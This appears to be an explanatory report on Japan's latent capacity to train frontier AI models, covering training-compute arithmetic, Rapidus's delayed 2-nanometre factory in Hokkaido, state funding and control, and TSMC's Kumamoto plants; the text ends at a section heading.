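# Japan's latent capacity for frontier AI: Rapidus, national computing programmes and SoftBank's capital

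## What frontier training needs and what latent capacity means

Japan's latent capacity for frontier AI is its ability to train, in the foreseeable future, an AI model as capable as the best in the world. No Japanese company or institute is known to have done so, but the country is paying for much of what this requires. The government backs Rapidus, a young chip company with a factory in Hokkaido, and subsidises firms that train Japanese-language models. Public institutes run large computers for AI research. SoftBank, a Tokyo investment group, holds a large stake in OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, and finances data centres in the United States.

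Latent capacity matters for AI governance because a state that agreed to hold back from frontier AI could keep its factories, machines and engineers, and start later. How soon it could start and how far it would get depend on exactly what it has.

### What goes into a training run

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters, to predict what comes next in a text. Training from scratch begins with random parameters. The model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and after each batch a program slightly adjusts the parameters in the direction that would have improved the predictions. Repeating this over trillions of tokens takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Engineers count this arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOP) and measure a machine's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A frontier training run uses about as much computation as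 went into training the most capable models of the day.

The arithmetic runs on accelerators, chips built for this kind of work. Analysts compare them in "H100-equivalents", based on Nvidia's H100, which has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. One newer chip may count as two or three H100-equivalents.

A chip runs below its peak speed when it has to wait for data. Each accelerator therefore needs high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that sit beside its processor, and a run on tens of thousands of accelerators needs a network fast enough to keep them synchronised. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a real run achieves, often 30 to 45 percent. The H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, has the same peak speed but weaker memory and network links. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute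 spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) therefore assumes a utilisation of only 15 to 35 percent for it. Two countries that have the same number of chips with the same peak speed can thus differ by a factor of two in how much training they can do.

Frontier training also needs electricity, data and people. In 2024 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, broke down the cost of developing models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Hardware took 47 to 67 percent, research staff 29 to 49 percent and energy only 2 to 6 percent. The energy share somewhat understates the difficulty with electricity, which is mostly getting hundreds of megawatts delivered to one place. Even a developer with plenty of money can wait years for a grid connection. Experienced staff are also scarce. Few people have kept a training run going across tens of thousands of accelerators for months, and a government cannot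 procure them as it would hardware.

Training data comes largely from the web, with code, books and licensed material added. Developers also train on the output of other companies' models, a practice known as distillation. Denain and Wu cite a disclosure by the American developer Anthropic that MiniMax, a Chinese company, extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's model Claude. Distillation is a shortcut for a country that starts late, but it depends on access to another developer's frontier model.

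### Two formulas for the size of a run

The computation in a training run can be worked out from the model or from the machine. Starting from the model:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is roughly the number of operations that training takes per parameter per token. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as many, which adds four more.

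Many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only some of the parameters are active for any one token, and the formula counts only those. Such a model can therefore need much less training compute than its total size suggests. For example, training a model with a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active, on 15 trillion tokens takes about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is far below the frontier.

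Starting from the machine:

training FLOP = number of accelerators × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds

Llama 3.1 405B, which the American company Meta released in 2024, is a convenient test because Meta published so much about it. The model has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The first formula gives 6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ × 1.56 × 10¹³, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's figure. Meta reported using 30.84 million hours of H100 time. At peak speed those hours would have produced 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so overall utilisation was about 35 percent. Spread across 16,384 H100s, the most Meta used at once, those hours amount to 78 days.

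Nobody outside the company can do this calculation for most newer models, because developers no longer publish the inputs. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* reproduces data from Epoch AI, which prefers to count operations where it can because the hardware method requires guessing utilisation. Epoch gives its "confident" estimates a margin of error of a factor of three in either direction, and its "speculative" ones a factor of 31.

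The first formula also leaves out part of modern training. After learning to predict text, a model goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and a program rewards the successful attempts. Generating these attempts takes computation that the factor of 6 does not cover, and this step uses the chips less efficiently than ordinary training.

### Where the frontier stands in late 2026

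The largest training run for which Epoch AI gives a figure is that of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI. It used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 13 times as much as Llama 3.1 405B, but is almost certainly no longer the record. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. The chips were Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation, each roughly 2.5 times as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. OpenAI has not said how long the run took. At 35 percent utilisation, 100,000 such chips would perform about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days and 1.4 × 10²⁷ in 180 days. So 10²⁷ FLOP is a reasonable benchmark for a frontier run in late 2026, with an uncertainty of perhaps a factor of three.

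The table shows the chips, money and power needed for training runs of several sizes, assuming each run lasts 90 days at 35 percent utilisation. The costs use the rental price that Denain and Wu assume, $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. The power figures assume about 0.84 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, the efficiency of the chips planned for Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee.

| Training FLOP | Example | H100-equivalents for 90 days | Cost at rental prices | Power for the computers |
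|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Llama 3.1 405B | 14,000 | $46–91 million | 12 MW |
| 10²⁶ | | 37,000 | $120–240 million | 31 MW |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | Grok 4 | 190,000 | $0.6–1.2 billion | 160 MW |
| 10²⁷ | GPT-6 Astra (rough estimate) | 370,000 | $1.2–2.4 billion | 310 MW |

A developer can use fewer chips by training for longer. The 10²⁷ run needs only about 120,000 H100-equivalents if it lasts nine months instead of three. Longer runs eventually stop making economic sense, because a developer who waits can start with better chips and methods and finish just as soon. Epoch AI puts this limit at about nine months.

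Rental prices probably overstate what the largest developers pay. *The price of the frontier*, by the writer Dror Poleg, charts Epoch AI's cost estimates, which spread the purchase price of the hardware over its working life. By these estimates, the most expensive training run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. The estimates cover only some models, so the most expensive run may well have cost more.

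Either way, the final run costs less than the experiments, failed attempts and unreleased models that precede it. Denain and Wu found that final runs accounted for 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, 12.3 percent at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. At those ratios, a developer that spends $1.2 billion on a final run spends roughly $5 billion to $12 billion on research computing in total. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on all computing and infrastructure, including the cost of serving customers, in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

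The largest data centres have room for more than one such run. Colossus 2, owned by Musk's SpaceXAI, was the largest in operation in September 2026, with an estimated 946 megawatts of IT power (power for the computers, excluding cooling). By November a site that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, had passed it with about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Their ranking is uncertain, because each estimate has only about an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. Colossus 2 still leads in computing capacity, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, about four times what the 10²⁷ run in the table would use. Epoch AI estimates the cost of the finished site at $58 billion.

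The computation used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of those runs about 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The gap between the two rates roughly matches the improvement in chips, which deliver 49 percent more performance per dollar each year.

The fivefold pace probably won't last. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter now grows only 2.5-fold a year, so frontier runs can keep up the old pace only by taking a larger share of the world's chips or by lasting longer. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth since 2018, and Epoch AI expects them to reach the nine-month limit around 2027. New models also don't always use more computation than earlier ones. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 took less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had moved its effort to the later stages of training,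 where an extra dollar bought more improvement.

For a country that has yet to start, the frontier's growth rate matters as much as its current level. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. If the frontier kept growing fivefold a year, it would be 25 times higher by the time the site opened. At 2.5-fold a year, it would be about six times higher. A government that sized its project for the models of December 2026 would therefore be well behind the frontier when the site opened.

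### Latent capacity

Latent capacity means the factories, machines, skills and money that would let a state build, within a foreseeable time, something it has not built or has stopped building. The idea comes from nuclear policy, where analysts call a state "latent" if its civilian reactors, fuel plants and engineers would let it make a bomb it has chosen not to make. Japan is one of their standard examples.

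When applied to AI, the definition needs a date because the frontier moves. GPT-4 was the frontier in 2023 at about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a run of that size is now around a fiftieth of the yardstick. A state whose machines stay the same loses its capacity for frontier work within a couple of years. It can still build what the frontier developers built earlier, and may do so at lower cost because it knows which ideas worked, though the size of the saving is unclear. Denain and Wu reasoned that a follower should spend less on experiments and more on final runs, and looked for this pattern in their figures. They found that MiniMax fits it and Z.ai does not, and they call the evidence inconclusive.

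For Japan, catching up may mean either matching the best models of the day or reaching a fixed level of capability that worries other governments. The second is much easier, and it may be the one that matters for an agreement on dangerous capabilities.

Discussions of Japan's position also tend to run together three separate questions:

1. Can Japan make the chips?
2. Can it obtain enough of them, from anywhere, and run them?
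3. Can it train a competitive model on them?

A yes to one of these questions is weak evidence of a yes to the others. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips but has no frontier developer. MiniMax makes no chips and rents all its research computing from cloud companies. It spent $141 million on that computing in a year, far less than OpenAI spends, and still produced models that people use around the world. A chip factory in Hokkaido therefore matters to the first question, and to the second only if foreign suppliers stop selling. Buying 100,000 Nvidia chips would help with the second but not the first. SoftBank's shares in OpenAI do not directly settle any of the three, since owning part of a San Francisco company puts neither machines nor engineers in Japan.

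In discussions of an international pause, latent capacity usually means the ability to resume frontier training. That describes the United States and China, but Japan would be starting for the first time. In mid-2025 Epoch AI searched for every publicly disclosed model trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, a level the leading developers had passed two years before, and found 33. Most came from American and Chinese developers, with two from the French company Mistral and one from Aramco, the Saudi oil company. None was Japanese. The search could have missed a model, and Epoch AI could not determine whether another 22 met the threshold. Still, there is no public record of a Japanese developer training a frontier model, then or since, so the country's teams have yet to show that they can do the work at that scale, even if Japan has enough machines and money.

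## Rapidus and its 2-nanometre factory in Hokkaido

Rapidus is Japan's attempt to make the most advanced processors at home. It is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. Its only factory, at Chitose in Hokkaido, has yet to start commercial production. Eight Japanese companies founded Rapidus in 2022: Toyota, the car-parts maker Denso, Sony, the telecoms group NTT, the electronics company NEC, SoftBank, the memory-chip maker Kioxia and MUFG Bank. The state has since put in many times more money than these companies have.

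Rapidus built the factory for the "2-nanometre" process node, a generation of chip manufacturing whose name no longer measures any part of the chip. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that dominates advanced chipmaking, began volume production of 2-nanometre chips in late 2025. Japan's chipmakers stopped developing newer generations at around 40 nanometres, so Rapidus is trying to skip many generations. A working 2-nanometre line would be more than good enough for AI training, since the Grace Blackwell chips that OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra come from TSMC's older 4-nanometre generation.

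### A process from IBM

Rapidus developed its process with IBM, which announced a 2-nanometre process in 2021 and took on Rapidus as a partner in December 2022. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (2026), Rapidus sent more than 150 engineers to the Albany NanoTech Complex in New York, where IBM does its chip research, during 2023 and 2024. About 80 of them later returned to Chitose to transfer the process and tune it for production. IBM could show Rapidus how to build the transistors, but it gave up its chip factories in 2015 and had no recent experience of mass production, so Rapidus has to learn that itself.

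The process uses gate-all-around transistors. A transistor is a switch in which a voltage on the gate turns the current through the channel on or off. As engineers shorten the channel to fit more transistors on a chip, the gate controls the current less well, and some leaks through even when the switch is off. In the previous design, the FinFET, the channel is an upright fin and the gate touches three of its sides. In a gate-all-around transistor, the channel is a stack of thin silicon sheets and the gate wraps around all sides of each one, which reduces the leakage. To build the stack, the factory lays down alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, etches away the silicon-germanium and fills the gaps with gate material. Small differences in the thickness of a sheet or the filling of a gap change how the transistor behaves.

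Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints the finest patterns on chips because its light has a shorter wavelength, 13.5 nanometres compared with 193 in older machines. A scanner reflects the light off a patterned mask onto a wafer, the silicon disc on which many chips are made. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV scanners. Rapidus works with imec, a Belgian research institute, on using them for 2-nanometre patterns.

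Rapidus differs from its rivals mainly in how it moves wafers through the factory. Other chip factories process wafers in batches at many steps. Rapidus processes them one at a time at every step, measures each one, and feeds the measurements into AI models that look for the causes of defects. Each machine produces less this way, but wafers don't have to wait for a batch to fill, and engineers can try a different setting on each one.

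Faster production should help engineers learn more quickly. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps over weeks or months before anyone can test the finished chips. A team can complete four rounds of trial and correction in a year if each takes three months, or eight or nine if each takes six weeks. Fast turnaround should also appeal to customers who want small numbers of many different chips. These benefits are plausible, but Rapidus has published no figures showing that its engineers are learning faster than TSMC's did.

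### From first exposure to a design kit

Construction at Chitose began in September 2023. ASML delivered the EUV scanner in December 2024, and the scanner made its first exposure on 1 April 2025. The pilot line started that month with around 150 engineers running more than 200 machines, DIGITIMES reported at the time.

In July 2025, only three months after the first exposure, Rapidus announced that its first trial wafers contained working gate-all-around transistors. But its president, Atsuyoshi Koike, did not disclose how many of the chips worked, according to Bloomberg's *Japan Inches Toward AI Goals With Rapidus' First Chip Prototype* (2025).

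The next milestone was a process design kit, the set of rules and models that chip designers need to design for a foundry's process. Rapidus released an early version, for evaluation only, in December 2025. In April 2026 Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) reported in *Rapidus株式会社の事業の進捗状況について* (2026) that the research was on schedule and that Rapidus had more than 1,000 regular staff. The ministry then released the next year's research money, with two main conditions for the factory. By March 2027 Rapidus was to issue the full design kit and meet an annual target for wafer defect density. METI has not published the target.

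Rapidus planned to start production in the second half of fiscal 2027, between October 2027 and March 2028. Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus targets mass 2nm chip production in 2027, quadruples capacity ramp up* gives the planned output as 6,000 wafers per month at first and about 25,000 within a year. The higher rate equals about 300,000 wafers a year, which is less than the largest factories of the established foundries can process.

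Chiang and Wang, in *Rapidus tackles three major challenges; initial production yield target set at 50%*, reported that the company initially aims for half the chips on each wafer to work. At that yield, each working chip carries the manufacturing cost of two. Rapidus has not yet published a yield for anything it has made.

Rapidus plans to start building a second Hokkaido factory in fiscal 2027 and to make 1.4-nanometre chips there in 2029, according to TrendForce's *Rapidus Reportedly Eyes 2029 1.4nm Production with 2nd Hokkaido Fab* (2025). TSMC is aiming to produce its own 1.4-nanometre chips in the second half of 2028. If both companies met their targets, Rapidus's lag would shrink from about two years to about one. But Rapidus would have to begin building the 1.4-nanometre factory before it had shown that it could run the 2-nanometre one.

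### No working SRAM by the summer

On 10 November 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that Rapidus had not yet made working SRAM, the fast memory built into a processor. According to a Chinese summary of the report, 东方财富网's *日本芯片初创Rapidus或无法如期量产 关键SRAM技术未能取得突破* (2026), Rapidus had needed stable SRAM by the summer to keep 2-nanometre production on schedule, and was therefore at least several months behind. Dust and particles in the clean room had also been a persistent problem. Bloomberg's sources thought Rapidus might still succeed after a delay of perhaps several years.

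A company with working transistors in July 2025 could still lack working memory in November 2026 because the transistors in an SRAM cell must be matched in strength as well as work individually. A standard cell stores one bit in a loop of four transistors, and two more connect the loop to the wires used for reading and writing. When the processor reads the cell, the loop must be strong enough to keep its bit despite the disturbance from the wires. When the processor writes to the cell, the connecting transistors must be strong enough to flip the bit. These requirements conflict, so the strengths of the six transistors must stay within a narrow range of one another. Otherwise, the cell can lose its bit or fail to take a new one, even if each transistor would pass a test alone.

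A processor also needs a great many cells. The 50 megabytes of second-level cache on an Nvidia H100 take about 400 million. If each cell has a small chance *p* of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that all *N* cells on a chip work is:

(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e^(−pN)

If a chip has 400 million SRAM cells and one cell in 100 million fails, the average chip has four bad cells, and only about 2 percent of chips have none. Designers add spare rows and columns to replace a few bad cells, but spares cannot rescue a chip with thousands. Designers also pack SRAM more tightly than almost anything else on a chip, so uneven printing and stray particles do the most damage there. *日本2nm，悬了！* (金融界, 2026) likewise treats SRAM as a test of whether a manufacturing process is mature. The July 2025 demonstration required only that some transistors switch on and off properly.

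Rapidus has neither confirmed nor denied the SRAM report. Its spokesperson said that the company was still working towards production in the second half of fiscal 2027 and that details of its research were confidential, according to EconoTimes' *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production* (2026). The company also cited a September finding by a panel of outside experts, commissioned by a government agency, that the research was making progress. Its chairman, Tetsuro Higashi, had said in October that the project was on schedule but gave no details.

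None of this contradicts Bloomberg, because a project can make progress and still miss a milestone. The business newspaper Nikkei partly supported Bloomberg's report three weeks later. According to 环球网's *研发卡壳，日本"芯片国家队"推迟出货* (2026), which relays the Nikkei article, the performance of the memory cells is improving well behind schedule. This is milder than Bloomberg's version because it suggests that Rapidus has cells of some kind that don't yet perform well enough. On either account, memory is holding up the process.

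### AI chips put back to fiscal 2028 or later

The Nikkei article of 3 December 2026 was mainly about a different delay. Rapidus had planned to issue two design kits in fiscal 2026, a standard one for chips in cars and robots and a high-performance one for AI data centres. It now expects the standard kit as early as the start of 2027 and the high-performance kit around 2028 (Faisal, 2026, *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028*). Chips designed with the standard kit can still go into production in the second half of fiscal 2027, though probably in small numbers. Full-scale production of AI data-centre chips moves to fiscal 2028 or later.

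Rapidus confirmed the delay to Reuters the same day. Its spokesperson blamed the pace of AI, which had led prospective chip-design customers to ask for more demanding specifications. The Reuters account differs from Nikkei's on one point. In the version reported in 凤凰网科技's *日本"全村希望" Rapidus宣布推迟尖端芯片生产* (2026), Rapidus had originally planned to serve every customer with a single kit. In both accounts, the company moves from a single launch to a staged one.

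Both kits are for the same 2-nanometre process, but an AI company can't simply use the standard one. A kit contains models of particular transistors, a library of small ready-made circuits, memory blocks, and rules for laying them out. Designers of chips for cars and robots mostly want low power and reliability from a fairly small chip. An accelerator runs huge numbers of arithmetic units at high speed for months. It needs transistors that deliver more current, wiring that can supply hundreds of watts without the voltage sagging, and very fast connections to high-bandwidth memory. Rapidus was still due to build the library of circuits that connect its chips to memory during fiscal 2026, according to METI's *Rapidus社への追加支援の決定* (2026).

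An engineer could probably design some sort of accelerator with the standard kit. A country cut off from every other supplier might accept it, but a commercial customer who can buy from TSMC would not.

The new date also looks tight. Designing a large processor usually takes more than a year, and manufacturing the first wafers takes months more. If the high-performance kit arrives during 2028, customers who wait for it will struggle to have chips in volume production by March 2029, when fiscal 2028 ends. Some may save time by starting from preliminary versions. Still, "fiscal 2028 or later" is best read as the earliest possible date, and meeting it depends on Rapidus solving its SRAM problem in the meantime.

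Starting with the easier product is normal practice. TSMC offers separate kits for different uses and brings the less demanding chips into production first. Rapidus's plan to launch everything at once was unusual, and the company may be better off without it. But the staged launch reverses the order of its sales plan. METI's *Rapidus株式会社の実施計画の概要*, a summary of the business plan the ministry approved, has Rapidus winning orders for AI data-centre chips first and expanding into cars and robots afterwards. Rapidus will now start with the market it had planned to enter second, and wait for the large orders.

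### What the state has paid

Published totals for state support for Rapidus range from ¥2 trillion to ¥2.9 trillion, and two totals calculated differently both come to ¥2.6 trillion. Counting research contracts separately from shares resolves the differences.

Most of the money is for research. NEDO, the state's research funding agency, pays Rapidus to develop the process, up to a ceiling that METI approves each year. The ceilings were ¥70 billion in fiscal 2022, ¥260 billion in 2023, ¥590 billion in 2024, ¥802.5 billion in 2025 and ¥631.5 billion in 2026. They total ¥2.354 trillion, of which about ¥298 billion is for packaging. Reuters' figure of $15 billion is roughly equal to this total.

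The state has also bought shares through the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which is under METI. It paid ¥100 billion in February 2026 and ¥150 billion in June.

| Total | What it appears to count |
|---|---|
| ¥2.35 trillion | Research ceilings, fiscal 2022 to 2026 |
| ¥2.6 trillion to March 2027 | The same, plus ¥250 billion of shares |
| ¥2.6 trillion to March 2028 | Research only, including about ¥300 billion planned for fiscal 2027 |
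| ¥2.9 trillion | All of that research, plus the ¥250 billion of shares |

Particle.news' *Japan Adds ¥631.5 Billion to Rapidus, Backing 2nm Push to 2027* cites the ministry for the total up to March 2027. The research total up to March 2028 comes from METI's summary of the plan, and TrendForce reported the ¥2.9 trillion. METI has not published a breakdown that links all four figures, but the sums match to within rounding. The research figures are ceilings, so actual spending may be lower.

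Rapidus needs much more than this. It expects to invest about ¥7 trillion in total, up from an earlier estimate of roughly ¥5 trillion, according to Kyodo News' *Japanese government to invest 100 bil. yen in chipmaker Rapidus* (2025). METI's summary puts the 2-nanometre part at about ¥2.6 trillion for research and ¥1.6 trillion for production equipment. The 1.4-nanometre generation would take another ¥3 trillion or more.

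The state's contracts cover the research. Rapidus is counting largely on private money for the production equipment, with about ¥1 trillion from investors and more than ¥2 trillion in loans, some of them state-guaranteed. In February 2026, 32 companies invested ¥167.6 billion, which was more than the ¥130 billion Rapidus had expected from the round but only a sixth of the ¥1 trillion target. Together with the state's shares, this comes to about ¥420 billion, so Rapidus still has to find roughly ¥1.2 trillion of the ¥1.6 trillion. Lenders will want to see orders first, and the biggest orders now depend on a kit due around 2028.

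### What the state controls

The state is the largest shareholder but has limited its everyday power. IPA's voting share may exceed that of the largest private shareholder by no more than one percentage point. Tom's Hardware puts IPA's share of the vote at about 11.5 percent, with the rest of the state's stake in non-voting shares. METI's reasons are that it wants management to decide quickly and worries that a company under obvious state control would struggle to attract customers and investors.

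The state can take control of Rapidus if serious concerns arise about its management and talks with the company bring no improvement. IPA can then convert its non-voting shares into voting ones, with the aim of holding two-thirds of the votes or as close to that as possible. Two-thirds is enough to pass any resolution at a shareholders' meeting. Tom's Hardware estimates that a conversion would give the state about 60 percent.

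IPA also holds a "golden share", a single share that lets it veto major decisions such as dissolving the company or changing its articles. According to METI, Rapidus cannot change its approved plan without the minister's consent.

The state has even more control over the factory itself, because NEDO owns the buildings and equipment and leases them to Rapidus. The original agreement required Rapidus to buy them by fiscal 2027, but the government now intends to transfer them to the company in exchange for more shares.

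These powers could help preserve Japan's latent capacity if Rapidus ran out of money. An ordinary company in that position might sell its machines and lose its engineers within months. The Japanese state can block Rapidus's dissolution, take over its management and keep the Chitose factory running for as long as parliament funds it. However, the state cannot force the engineers to stay, and it would still need IBM to agree to keep helping with the process and ASML with the scanners.

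### Customers

No customer has signed an order for large volumes. When the pilot line opened in April 2025, Koike said Rapidus had 30 to 40 potential customers and expected fewer than ten to become long-term partners, because the factory is small. By early 2026 Rapidus was in talks with more than 60 companies and had given rough, non-binding price estimates to about ten.

The signed agreements mostly cover design. Tenstorrent, a Canadian chip company, agreed in 2023 to develop an AI accelerator with Rapidus for "edge" devices, which run AI models locally instead of in a data centre. Fujitsu is considering Rapidus for a 1.4-nanometre processor in the successor to Fugaku, Japan's best-known supercomputer, around 2029. According to an earlier report, Rapidus was close to winning orders from Broadcom, a large American designer of AI chips, with prototypes due in June 2025. No order has been publicly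 announced.

The lack of orders is not surprising at this stage, because a chip designer can't commit to a process before seeing the full design kit and some yield figures, and Rapidus has released neither. But the machines cost the same whether the factory makes 6,000 wafers a month or 25,000, so Rapidus would have to charge far more for each chip if the factory were half-empty. Rapidus expects to reach positive operating cash flow around fiscal 2029 and to sell shares to the public around fiscal 2031. Nikkei judged that the staged launch could make both goals harder to reach.

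### Whether the state should keep paying

Critics of the project point to Rapidus's inexperience. TSMC spent decades refining its methods, and no new company has reached the leading edge of chipmaking in a generation. Making a working process profitable mostly takes thousands of small fixes, which IBM could not supply because it no longer runs factories. The missing SRAM is the kind of problem one would expect from a first-time team.

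Rapidus also trails competitors that are still advancing. TSMC was producing 2-nanometre chips steadily for Apple by the summer of 2026, and Samsung sells them too. If Rapidus delivers its standard chips on time, it will be about two years behind. For AI data-centre chips the gap will be at least two and a half years, and by then TSMC expects to be starting on 1.4 nanometres. A customer would have to accept an unproven supplier with an older process, probably at a higher price.

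The government's answer rests partly on an expected shortage. METI's summary of the plan cites a 2025 forecast by Rapidus itself that the world supply of 2-nanometre chips in 2030 will fall short of demand by 10 to 30 percent. METI adds that other sources point to a similar gap. Customers who cannot get enough chips from TSMC would then have reason to try another supplier, but this would help Rapidus only if it has good yields by then.

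The ministry's review was also unusually thorough. Before the ministry chose Rapidus for investment in November 2025, its advisory council interviewed the company's managers several times, visited the site and used reports from two consultancies and a law firm (METI, 2025). The council found the plans for improving transistors and yields reasonable but acknowledged that customers were not yet assured, in an opinion summarised in METI's *次世代半導体等小委員会による答申（抄）*. But the council finished its work before Rapidus missed the SRAM milestone. Outsiders cannot check whether its judgement still holds, because METI withholds the technical evidence to protect the company's competitive position.

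Another argument for the factory is that it benefits Hokkaido. By early 2026, 51 semiconductor companies had decided to open offices in or around Chitose, and the site employed more than 2,000 construction workers a day. These benefits are real, but almost any spending on this scale would produce them.

The government's main argument is security. Most of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, and a war or blockade there could cut Japan off. In October 2026 the industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, promised to support Rapidus until it could fund itself, citing the importance of advanced chips to Japan's economic security. On this view, a Japanese factory would be valuable even if its chips were more expensive than TSMC's and two or three years behind, because Japan would still have a supply if it lost access to Taiwan's.

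The security case for Rapidus is stronger than the commercial one, and the critics' points about customers and prices do little to weaken it. The SRAM problem is a more serious objection, because Japan gains no security from a factory that can't make working processors. The security case also depends on Rapidus making the high-performance chips, the part of the plan that has slipped furthest. Japan could have domestically made processors suitable for AI training from about 2029 if the company's latest dates hold, or from the early 2030s if Bloomberg's sources are right about a delay of several years.

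## TSMC's plants in Kumamoto

Japan's other route to advanced processors is to host a foreign company that already makes them. TSMC runs one plant in Kumamoto prefecture, on the southern island of Kyushu, and is building a second beside it. In October 2026 the government approved a plan for the second plant to make 3-nanometre chips from December 2028. TSMC has made such chips in volume since 2022, so the technical risk is much lower than at Rapidus. But the Japanese state has far less control, because TSMC decides who gets the chips.

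### JASM and the first plant

A joint venture called Japan Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing (JASM) owns both plants. TSMC and Sony's chip subsidiary announced it on 9 November 2021, according to TIPLO's *TSMC to build new plant in Japan* (2021). When METI certified the first plant for a subsidy in June 2022, TSMC held a majority of JASM, Sony less than 20 percent and Denso more than 10 percent.

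The second plant reduced the Japanese partners' stakes in JASM. Under METI's certified plan for the plant, from February 2024, TSMC would hold about 86.5 percent, Sony 6 percent, Denso 5.5 percent and Toyota 2 percent once all the capital is paid in. The three partners' combined 13.5 percent is too little to block a major resolution, which takes more than a third of the votes at a Japanese company. The state owns no shares in JASM, not even a golden share like the one it holds in Rapidus.

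The first plant entered mass production in late 2024. It mainly makes 12- to 28-nanometre logic chips for cars and industrial equipment, according to *Taiwan government approves TSMC's 3nm upgrade for second Japan fab* (Tseng and Shih, 2026). METI's plan describes the plant's customers as mainly Japanese. Two of its owners, Sony and Denso, are natural buyers, since Sony puts logic chips beneath its image sensors and Denso builds car electronics. But TSMC introduced its 28-nanometre process in 2011, and it is too old for modern AI accelerators.

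### The plan approved in October 2026

TSMC originally planned to make 6- and 12-nanometre chips at the second plant. On 5 February 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi that the plant would make 3-nanometre chips instead because of growing demand for AI, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC to make advanced 3nm chips in Japan* (2026). Weak demand for car chips also played a part. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly to Upgrade Kumamoto 2nd Plant to 3nm* (2026) describes it as hurting TSMC's Japanese business.

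METI announced its approval on 16 October. The main terms, according to a report by Taiwan's Central News Agency carried in Newtalk's *台積電在熊本建3奈米廠 日本批准補助資格* (2026), are that the second plant will make 6,000 wafers per month in its first phase and the first plant will stop making 12- to 16-nanometre chips.

| Plan | Process nodes | Wafers per month | Start of production | Investment | Maximum subsidy |
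|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First plant, 2022 | 22/28 and 12/16 nm | 55,000 | December 2024 | $8.6 billion | ¥476 billion |
| First plant, 2026 | 22/28 nm | 45,000 | Already running | No new figure | No new figure |
| Second plant, 2024 | 6 and 12 nm | 48,000 | Late 2027 (first shipment) | $12.2 billion | ¥732 billion |
| Second plant, 2026 | 3 nm | 6,000 (first phase) | December 2028 | About $17 billion | Depends on the fiscal 2027 budget |

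The figures for the 2024 plan leave out a 40-nanometre line that TSMC intended to build without a subsidy. According to Evertiq's *TSMC targets 3nm production at second Japan fab by 2028* (2026), TSMC once planned to make 100,000 wafers a month at the two plants together. The approved plans now total 51,000 a month.

TSMC's 12- and 16-nanometre chips use FinFET transistors, while its 22- and 28-nanometre chips use an older, flat design. After the 12- and 16-nanometre lines close, TSMC will make only the older kind in Japan until a newer process arrives in Kumamoto in December 2028.

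### Why 3 nanometres matters for AI accelerators

A newer process fits more transistors on a chip and uses less energy for each operation. TSMC advertises the newer process as having about 1.6 times the logic density of its 5-nanometre generation and using roughly 30 percent less power at the same speed. Density matters because lithography machines limit the size of a single chip, so a designer who wants more arithmetic units has to make them smaller. Lower power use lets a data centre with a fixed grid connection run more chips.

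AI companies are therefore moving to this generation. Nvidia's Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, is a 3-nanometre design, and so is Amazon's Trainium3. In October 2026 TSMC announced another 3-nanometre plant, in the Taiwanese city of Tainan, and Wei attributed the decision to strong customer demand (Liu, *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up*). TSMC is also converting some of its 5-nanometre capacity to 3-nanometre production (Evertiq, *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan*, 2026). The Tainan plant should start in the first half of 2028, before Kumamoto.

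The new plan gives Japan much better chips than the original would have, but far fewer of them. The original plan would also have had some value for AI. Nvidia's A100, the chip OpenAI reportedly used to train GPT-4, was made on TSMC's 7-nanometre generation, which is closely related to the 6-nanometre process once intended for Kumamoto. Matching the peak speed of a group of H100s takes about three times as many A100s and nearly twice the electricity. A country with no other supplier could have accepted that, and 48,000 wafers a month is a large supply.

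### Why the planned output fell

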